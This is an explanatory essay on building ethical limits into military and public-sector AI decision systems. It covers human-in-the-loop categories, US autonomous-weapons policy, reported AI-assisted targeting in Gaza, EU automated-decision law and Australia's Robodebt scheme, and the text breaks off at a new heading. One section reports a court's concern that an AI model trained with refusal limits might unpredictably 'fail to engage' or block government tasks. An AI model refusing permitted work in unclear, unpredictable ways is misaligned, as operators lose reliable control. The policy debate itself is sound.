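# Ethical-by-design requirements for AI decision systems in the military and the public sector

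## What ethical by design means for systems that decide

Ethical by design means that the people responsible for an automated decision system build moral and legal limits into it before use, instead of relying only on checking its results afterwards. The approach matters most where armed forces and public authorities let software identify or rank cases, recommend decisions or make them, and the outcome can deprive a person of life, liberty or income. Examples include a program that classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and one that selects benefit claims for investigation.

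Neither program makes a decision alone. The aircraft classifier's output reaches an operator through a screen, the operator works under rules of engagement (orders on when a unit may use force), and engineers trained the classifier on data that somebody chose years earlier. A decision architecture is the whole arrangement of software, data, interfaces, people and rules through which an organisation makes and carries out a decision. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, similarly describes military targeting in terms of "distributed agency", which people and machines share across many locations and networked systems. A limit can therefore be code that blocks a launch, a screen that shows the operator how uncertain a classification is, or a rule that two people must agree. Harm can also arise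 from the way the parts interact, even when each part works as its makers specified.

### Delegation and the human place in the loop

Delegation means giving a machine any stage of a decision, from gathering information to carrying out the act. Military writers often divide these stages using American colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Much of what armies now automate falls in the early stages. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision-support systems there. These systems inform or recommend while a person formally decides. They have existed since the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand as decision trees. Current ones learn patterns from data. They turn raw intelligence into a picture of the situation (observe and orient), and some also generate and rank courses of action (the start of decide).

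The label still covers very different systems. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors and social media posts and, according to the company, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, matches faces against billions of images scraped from the internet. Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another, so people who debate "military AI" in general talk past each other. Requirements therefore need to specify different tests for different systems. A test of a face matcher can measure how often it names the wrong person, but a platform that merges dozens of sources needs a test for summaries that mislead by leaving things out.

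At the other end of the loop stands the autonomous weapon system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines it as a weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Between a system that only advises and a weapon that acts alone, the usual vocabulary describes where the person stands:

- With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves.
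- With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

The American categories match these only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon, the nearest equivalent of human in the loop, may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, the equivalent of human on the loop, still counts as autonomous under the directive because it needs no approval before it fires.

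Written definitions still leave boundaries unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning across governments, companies and campaigners. The article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether they may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Under the directive's glossary, a general class such as a model of tank is not a specific target group, so the operator cannot simply approve "tanks". But the glossary leaves open how long a group remains the one the operator chose.

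Hardware does not determine whether a system is autonomous or semi-autonomous either. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission by itself with an operator on the loop to supervise it. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The same drone can thus fall into either category, depending on the procedure for using it. This is a good reason to treat the decision architecture, rather than the machine, as the thing that needs designing. But if a limit exists only in procedure, someone can remove it by changing the procedure, without modifying the drone.

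People disagree about whether it is sensible to demand a human "in the loop". Ash Carter, US Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, established the original version of the directive in 2012 as Deputy Secretary. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it avoids the phrase "man in the loop". In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) calls that phrase technically ignorant and infeasible because the machines are meant to work faster than people and often out of contact with them. He adds that homing missiles have steered themselves to their targets for decades. His argument works against requiring a person to approve every step of a computation, but it is much weaker against requiring a person to approve every target, which the semi-autonomous category already requires and the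 crew firing a homing missile normally does. Many campaigners want meaningful human control, a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgement, under which a system must respond to human moral reasons and people who understand it must be answerable for its acts.

These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

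### Why checking afterwards is not enough

Most institutions control decisions by reviewing them afterwards. Auditors sample files, courts hear complaints, and inquiries follow disasters. This works tolerably when errors surface before many more have followed, are few enough to correct one by one, and can be undone. Internet advertising meets all these conditions, as Carter notes. Showing a product to someone who will not buy it costs almost nothing, so the industry can tolerate mistakes and learn from them.

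If a machine completes a decision in seconds, a review that takes a week arrives after thousands of further decisions of the same kind. Scale makes this worse because every copy of a program has the same faults. A careless official harms the people whose cases they handle, whereas a wrong threshold in a national system harms everyone on the wrong side of it at the same time and in the same way. Irreversibility matters most in war, where an investigation of a mistaken strike cannot bring back the dead. It also matters in public administration, where repaying money that was wrongly withheld does not restore a home that a family lost in the meantime.

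Carter wrote the 2012 policy because he had pictured himself facing the cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders and answering that the machine did it. He thought the public would rightly reject that answer as immoral, so the ethical work had to be done earlier, and he describes three ways to do it. Engineers can make ethics a design criterion of the algorithm, though he expects them to call this impossible until a buyer makes it a condition of purchase. Auditors can examine where the data came from, who labelled it, and whether some group is missing from part of it. Those who choose the application can apply more scrutiny when the stakes are higher.

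Carter also wants limits on the process around the machine. His best example is the rule that two people with the same qualification must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear bomb. The rule bound even the Secretary of Defense, and it is a process measure that exists alongside design measures such as coded locks on the bomb. Carter contrasts these safeguards with the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that suffered two crashes. By his account, the makers dropped an established requirement that the flight-control software take readings from two sensors, and the regulator did not check the changes thoroughly. The comparison helps explain why ethical by design covers the organisation as well as the code. Value sensitive design, which derives technical requirements from the values of the people a system affects, is one way to decide what both should secure.

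*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) stresses that tests of a learning system yield statistics about its accuracy and do not predict what it will do in a particular case. A limit such as "never fire on a civilian aircraft" is therefore only as reliable as the classifier that identifies civilian aircraft. Some limits depend less on recognition. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires that a weapon complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break it off or ask an operator for further input. A system can enforce most of this requirement with a clock and a map, even when its classifier is wrong.

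Building limits in also has a drawback that its advocates mention less often. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and a system will apply a badly chosen limit as consistently as it repeats any other fault. Later checks are still needed to find such limits. The American rules do not promise an absence of harm either. The U.S. Department of Defense states that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible risk, which would mean never engaging. Ethical by design requires someone to define what is acceptable before the first engagement.

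### Inherent and created time pressure

The usual argument for delegating decisions to AI is lack of time. Sometimes events impose the time limit, and no manager can extend it. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time a government must detect it, confirm that the warning is real and choose a response.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will give leaders more time to think by reading sensor data faster, as some planners hope. Even a highly accurate detector can raise a rare false alarm, and since a false alarm might start a nuclear war, somebody has to verify every alarm. Verification takes longer when nobody can see why the software reached its result, and it may use up all the time saved by faster processing. They give no timings, so their argument does not prove that the net gain is zero, but it does show that planners cannot count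 the time saved in processing as time gained for judgement until they have subtracted the time spent checking.

In other cases an organisation creates the pressure by choosing a faster tempo. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of the Israeli army's reported use of AI systems to list bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on unnamed insiders, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Staff still had to approve each target. One source described the work as a factory in which superiors judged people by the number of targets they produced, and another spoke of giving each target about 20 seconds. If these accounts are accurate, the time pressure came from the volume of targets, the number of reviewers and the way commanders measured performance, all of which commanders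 could have changed.

The remedy for time pressure depends on its origin. An organisation that created the pressure can restore time for judgement by slowing down or hiring reviewers, though its output will fall. Where the pressure is inherent in the task, this isn't possible, so designers must decide beforehand what the system does when no human makes a judgement in time.

Rivalry between armies blurs the line. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and its report, which NDTV carried in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes passages that foresee a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring". The doctrine lists a faster tempo of operations among the expected benefits and states that the speed of future war and adversaries'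 progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which describes present practice and does not contradict a plan for later. The Pentagon's organization is changing too, with a new Autonomous Warfare Command due to reach initial capability by October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Each army must adapt to its enemy's speed, but together the armies create the pressure they cite, and none can remove it by slowing down alone. An army can still ask whether an enemy's speed really sets the deadline for a given task, as it does for a missile in flight but usually does not for a list of buildings to bomb next week.

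### The duties a system must serve

The limits come largely from law that is older than the software. In armed conflict, three duties govern every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Created time pressure bears most directly on precautions, because a commander who could have allowed more time for verification will struggle to claim that no more was feasible. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice reported in Gaza breached this duty, though their conclusion can be no more reliable than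 the press accounts it is based on.

Public administration has its own duties, which vary by country but share a core. An authority needs a legal basis for its actions towards a person. It must give reasons, hear the person before deciding against them, and allow an appeal. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union includes the hearing and the reasons in a right to good administration, and the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare recipient must have a hearing before the state ends the payments. Each duty constrains how a system can be designed. If software gives a caseworker only a risk score, the caseworker can't give the claimant reasons specific enough to respond to.

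### Two invented examples

Example A is an invented base-defence system that has 40 seconds between detecting an aircraft and the last useful moment to fire. Classifying the aircraft takes 12 seconds and launching takes 6, which leaves 22 seconds for human judgement. This remaining time is the time budget. A false alarm, in which a harmless aircraft is treated as an attacker, could bring down an airliner that has strayed off course, and a missed detection could let an attacker destroy the base. The time pressure is largely inherent because it comes mainly from the attacker's speed, although sensor placement also affects it.

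Under the American directive, such a system might not need the senior officials' approval that other autonomous weapons require before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against time-critical or saturation attacks, if they select and engage equipment rather than people. Testing and legal review still apply. The directive thus waives the extra scrutiny for a class of weapon that leaves its operators very little time, presumably because its task is narrow and defensive.

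Example B, also invented, is a benefits office that screens 10,000 files a month. The office has overpaid in 2% of them. Its software flags 90% of the overpaid files and 5% of the others. A flag on a correct file is a false alarm, and an overpaid file without a flag is a missed detection. A flag takes nothing from a claimant until the office acts on it. A caseworker may open the file and ask the claimant for an explanation, or the office may automatically send a demand for repayment. The figures are the same in both cases. No attack forces the office to decide quickly, so if caseworkers have too little time for each file, it is because the office or its funders chose to give them too little.

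## Deciding which decisions may be delegated

Whether an organisation may delegate a decision depends on which part of the decision the machine takes over, so designers have to divide the decision into parts first. In example B, the benefits office, most people would rather let the software open a file for a caseworker than let it send the claimant a demand for money.

### Splitting a decision into stages

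Engineers long described automation on a single scale. The best-known version, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which can have a different level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) divides a task into similar stages but has no levels.

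Most disputes concern the middle of the scale. At level 5 (human in the loop), the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6 (human on the loop), it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards. If the operator freezes or is looking at another screen, the system still fires at level 6 but not at level 5.

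Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that designers pick a provisional level of automation for each stage and ask how it would change the person's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills. The designers then check how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The paper favours high levels for gathering and analysing information if the machine is reliable, and lower levels for choosing an action if a mistake would have serious consequences. It makes an exception when a person has no time to respond, such as when software pulls up a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground.

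One of the experiments behind this advice closely resembles example A. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Some received the computer's assessment of what the aircraft was, while others received its recommendation of what to do. Both kinds of help worked about equally well when the computer was right, but when it was wrong, performance fell more among the people who had received recommendations. A laboratory task can't establish how a trained crew would behave under attack, but the result gives a reason to be more careful about automating the choice than the analysis.

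The main weakness of the method is that its stages aren't independent. A person who chooses from a ranked list can choose only among the options that the analysis put there. In the reported Gaza practice, a human formally made every choice but had almost no time to question the list. Anyone who assigns the levels should therefore ask what the person choosing could still find out without the machine.

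### Judging each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues had cockpits and control rooms in mind, where people mostly agree on what a good outcome is. Decisions about the use of force and public benefits also raise legal questions. Four considerations cover most of what matters in deciding whether to delegate them.

- Severity is the harm that a plausible error does to the person affected, which an average over all cases can hide.
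- Reversibility depends on whether a correction restores what the person lost, and how soon.
- A stage needs discretion if someone must weigh things that no rule settled beforehand. Whether expected civilian harm is "excessive" is such a question. German administrative law contains a simple version of this test: since 2017 an authority may issue a fully automatic decision only if a legal provision permits it and the official would have had neither discretion nor room for judgement.
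- The time available is the only one of the four that can favour the machine, and it should count only when the pressure is inherent in the task.

Adding these factors into a single score would be a mistake, because a short deadline could then offset severity, and the method would delegate the fastest and deadliest decisions to machines. If a stage needs discretion but leaves no time for a person to exercise it, the whole plan is suspect and may need to be changed, for instance by keeping an automatic weapon switched off wherever airliners fly.

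| Stage | Example A: base defence | Example B: benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Radar and transponder signals: delegate | Matching of records: delegate, if the law lets the office combine them |
| Analyse | Classification in 12 seconds: delegate | Flagging of files: delegate |
| Choose | Radio warning: delegate. Firing: a person, within 22 seconds | Opening a file: delegate. Finding that a claimant owes money: a caseworker |
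| Act | Launch sequence after approval: delegate | Letter asking for an explanation: delegate. Demand or deduction: only after the caseworker's finding |

In example A, a radio warning to a harmless aircraft causes only a moment's alarm, so the system can send it unprompted and may gain information from the reply. The decision to fire should not be delegated, because it is as severe and irreversible as a decision can be and requires discretion. An aircraft that matches an attacker's profile may be a lost airliner with a broken transponder. This would change if the system faced only incoming rockets, because a mistaken shot at a rocket kills nobody aboard.

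In example B, 200 of the 10,000 files contain an overpayment. The software flags 180 of these, along with 490 files that are correct. If it sent demands automatically, 490 people a month who owe nothing would receive one. A letter asking for an explanation would also bother them, but it would not reduce their income. Letting the software close unflagged files on its own is less worrying. It will miss 20 overpayments, but the government can absorb that loss more easily than a claimant can absorb a false debt.

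### Whether a machine may choose to kill

Many people hold that the choice to kill a person should not be subject to any such weighing. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and a restriction to situations where no civilians are present. An unattended mode in example A would not meet that last condition if airliners pass nearby.

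UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", NDTV reports. In 2023, he and the ICRC's president asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The main talks, in Geneva, proceed by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

Much of the moral case for a ban rests on the dignity argument. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put a version of it to the Human Rights Council in 2013, and the philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related case the year before. The argument is roughly that taking a life can be justified only if someone has weighed the reasons for it, which requires understanding what death is to the person who dies. A machine doesn't understand this, so a weapon that picks a person out from sensor data kills without anyone having made the required judgement, and treats its victim as a pattern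 to match. On this view, the wrong lies in how the decision was made, so it would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Critics of the dignity argument answer that war has never offered such a death, since artillery kills people whom no gunner has seen. Defenders reply that somebody still judged that a particular position was worth shelling on a particular day, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon may have judged only that anyone in an area who fit a certain description could be killed. How much this differs from artillery depends on how tightly the commander has limited the area and the time. The harder objection is that a civilian who would have survived if a machine had made the decision gains nothing from being killed by human choice. On balance, the dignity argument gives a strong reason against weapons that target people and very little reason against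 those that intercept missiles, which is close to the ICRC's position.

Advocates of a ban also argue that an autonomous weapon can leave nobody fairly to blame for an unlawful killing.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for letting robots decide when to fire in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that soldiers shoot too early because they fear for their lives, take revenge, and see what they expect to see. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported hitting non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

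The survey shows how badly people can behave, but it doesn't measure how well a machine would do. Arkin offered a design and simulations, not a comparison in the field. Part of the benefit also doesn't require an autonomous weapon, since a remotely controlled vehicle has no crew to protect either, though it depends on its radio link. Targeting experts in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV hope that software will automatically check planned targets against public sources such as Google Maps and refer any anomaly to a human. The obvious background is the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. With such a check, software could flag a possible mistake, but a person would still decide whether to fire. The humanitarian argument is therefore much stronger for delegating the power to stop an attack than for delegating the power to start one.

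The American standard of "appropriate" human judgement bans no category of weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US delegation said the term was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and settings. It added that judgement over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. There is a good argument for this flexibility, since ships have for decades carried guns that can engage incoming missiles automatically, and requiring approval of each shot would leave the crew defenceless. But the standard sets no minimum level of judgement, and the department that wants the weapon decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

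### American policy in 2026

The standard works mainly through the senior approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires. Before formal development, these must come from the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier review no longer covers it. For example, a supplier with approval for a weapon that targets tanks can't retrain it to target trucks without new approval.

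The directive's limited scope matters at least as much. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, it excludes software that compiles a list of targets, although such a list can largely determine who is killed. The directive applies its special scrutiny to the last two stages of a decision and leaves analysis, where armies now use most of their AI, to other rules. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without imposing major new limits on development.

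The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions, which corresponds to level 6 or 7 on Sheridan's scale at the stages of choosing and acting. This description authorises no particular weapon, since it comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting and a doctrine does not repeal a directive. The passages reported by NDTV also include a warning against over-reliance on AI output and a reminder that commanders remain responsible under the law of war whatever tool they use. They acknowledge that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not provide.

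The memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon an occasion to write rules on which decisions may be delegated. It requires the Pentagon's new directive to respect the chain of command and to fit four policy aims: rapid adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct it when needed. An operator on the loop would satisfy this definition. The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the phrase about appropriate human judgement.

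The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive had become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". A framework that accompanied NSM-25 had prohibited certain uses of AI, including removing the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. That prohibition presumably lapsed too. Some protection survives in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A bipartisan bill from 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by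 Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed a firmer rule that would deny federal money to any autonomous launch system without meaningful human control.

The conventional-weapons proposal furthest along in Congress concerns organisation. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the provision is only in the Senate's version and largely mirrors the Pentagon's own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, but with more limited acquisition powers. The president can establish a command without new legislation if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but its commander would need Senate confirmation.

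The Pentagon is setting up the organisation that will use autonomous weapons faster than rules for those weapons are being published. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander, and lets the defense secretary delegate existing authorities if Congress passes no law. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", among other systems, by fiscal year 2028.

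### The dispute over a supplier's limits

While the government considered its own limits, the American AI company Anthropic, one of its suppliers, tried to set some by contract. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that a human should make the final decision to use force. Unlike the dignity argument, the reliability argument could be answered by better technology.

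After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company sued over both designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked a government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic puts its losses from the designation at billions of dollars.

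The appeals court's reasoning bears directly on ethical-by-design requirements. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority noted that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and that these had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote the statute to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

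Seventeen former national security officials backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that Hegseth decided first and gave reasons afterwards, since his formal determination came four days after his public announcement. They also warned that no company can keep a promise of safe development if the Pentagon can respond to any safeguard it dislikes with such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

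Neither ruling decides whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The dispute is over who may set the limit and where it sits. The Pentagon has a fair point that a refusal operators cannot predict is a hazard in combat. This is an argument against limits with unclear triggers, but a much weaker one against a clear limit the buyer knew about from the start. A supplier's limit is fragile in any case, because the buyer can switch to another supplier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on NSPM-11, mentions agreements with eight AI companies for the Pentagon's classified networks. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without federal approval, and to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. It leaves the government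 free to specify its own limits. In practice, a lasting limit on an American military system therefore has to come from the buyer or from Congress.

### What European law lets civil authorities delegate

European Union law limits which decisions civil authorities may delegate, and a buyer can't waive those limits. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly have to rely on such a law, so a parliament must have debated the delegation, at least in principle.

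Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an office could escape it by having an employee click "confirm" on every case. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and whose review is more than a token gesture. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, while banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. This makes it harder to avoid the article by splitting a decision into stages, because the court looked at which stage settled the outcome.

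In example B, automatic demands for repayment would clearly fall under Article 22. Flags that a caseworker examines would not, unless staff turn nearly every flag into a demand. In that case, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the flag itself is the decision.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. It classes some other uses as high-risk and permits them under conditions that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These high-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, which closely matches example B.

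EU law regulates a benefits flag in detail, but its main AI statute, the Act, does not cover the weapon in Example A. The Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. The recitals justify this partly on the ground that international law is the better framework for lethal force. If a police force later adopts a military surveillance system, the Act covers that use.

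Much of the Act has also been delayed. The duties for high-risk uses such as benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act already gave public authorities until August 2030 for high-risk systems already in service. Until these dates, the legal limits on delegating such decisions come mostly from Article 22 and national administrative law.

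### Robodebt

Australia had no equivalent of Article 22 when its government automated the recovery of welfare debts. The scheme, known as Robodebt, started as a pilot in 2015 and expanded nationwide in 2016. It used no machine learning. The AI Act would probably not have covered it, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. Article 22, however, applies to any automated processing of personal data.

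Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight because the amount of their benefit depended on it. The scheme compared these reports with the tax office's figure for the whole year. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Averaging produces false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the software flags unreported income and calculates that she must repay part of her benefits.

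Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for wage records. They used averaging mainly as a last resort. The new system replaced the investigation with a letter directing people to a website, where they had to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or had no payslips, the software averaged their income and a debt followed, often with a 10% penalty. Interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

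In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated in this way would not be consistent with the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside averaged debts in individual cases, but the government did not challenge those decisions in court or apply them to everybody else. In November 2019, it finally conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that an averaged income could not prove a debt.

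The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the figures the Federal Court used when it approved a class action settlement in June 2021. Under the settlement, the government repaid the money, dropped the remaining claims and added A$112 million, which included legal costs. In September 2025, after further evidence emerged, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

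A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that the 2015 cabinet proposal had left out the need for new legislation, and that officials had later gone to great lengths to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. She heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts, and wrote that she was confident there had been other such deaths. Her 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions in government.

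Nearly every consideration counts against delegating the Robodebt decisions. A false debt can be ruinous for someone on benefits, refunding the money years later does not undo the harm done in the meantime, and no event forced the government to hurry. The need for discretion is less obvious, because the averaging rule required no judgment. But under the law, a debt existed only if the person had actually been overpaid, and establishing that required someone to find out what the person had earned in particular fortnights.

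Having a person sign off at the end would not have made averaging lawful. The investigation mattered because a caseworker who had to obtain the wage records would have seen, in one file after another, that they contradicted the average. The department did not have the staff to investigate 20,000 cases a week, and the savings it had promised depended on skipping the investigations.

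## Turning ethical principles into testable requirements

The Robodebt software did what its designers had specified, but nobody had required it to send demands only to people who owed money. That rule would have been an ethical requirement. An ethical requirement is derived from a value and states what a system must do or never do, precisely enough that a test can show whether the system complies. Such requirements are hard to write because words like "fair" and "safe" are not testable as they stand. An engineer who replaces them with a number makes moral choices that others may not notice unless someone records them.

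### From values to requirements

Value sensitive design, which the American information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s, starts from the people a system affects. A design team analyses what the values at stake mean, studies the people concerned, and examines which features of the technology support or obstruct those values, moving back and forth between these tasks. Friedman's group also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it.

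One of the group's studies shows why it matters whom a team asks. A large screen in an office showed live video of the public plaza below. The researchers surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and, in a second study, interviewed 120 people, some from the office and some from the plaza. Most wanted some privacy even in a public place. Women raised concerns about equally often whether they were in the office or the plaza, whereas men's answers depended on where they were. In example A, the base-defence system, the passengers of a stray airliner are in the same position as the people in the plaza. In example B, the benefits office, the claimants are also in that position, because only caseworkers use the software.

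In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described a hierarchy for translating values into engineering, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what a value requires in a certain kind of situation, and a design requirement states what the product must measurably do. Van de Poel's example is housing for laying hens, where the value is animal welfare, one norm is enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum area per hen. An EU directive from 1999 sets that area at 750 square centimetres in the better-equipped type of cage, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. An inspector can check compliance with a tape measure, but can't determine that way whether the required area is enough space for a hen.

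A team therefore has to check the hierarchy in both directions. It traces each requirement up to the norm it serves and drops any requirement that serves none. It also works down from each norm, asking whether a system that passed every test would satisfy it. People who know the setting have to judge this, because testing the system can't settle it.

### IEEE 7000 step by step

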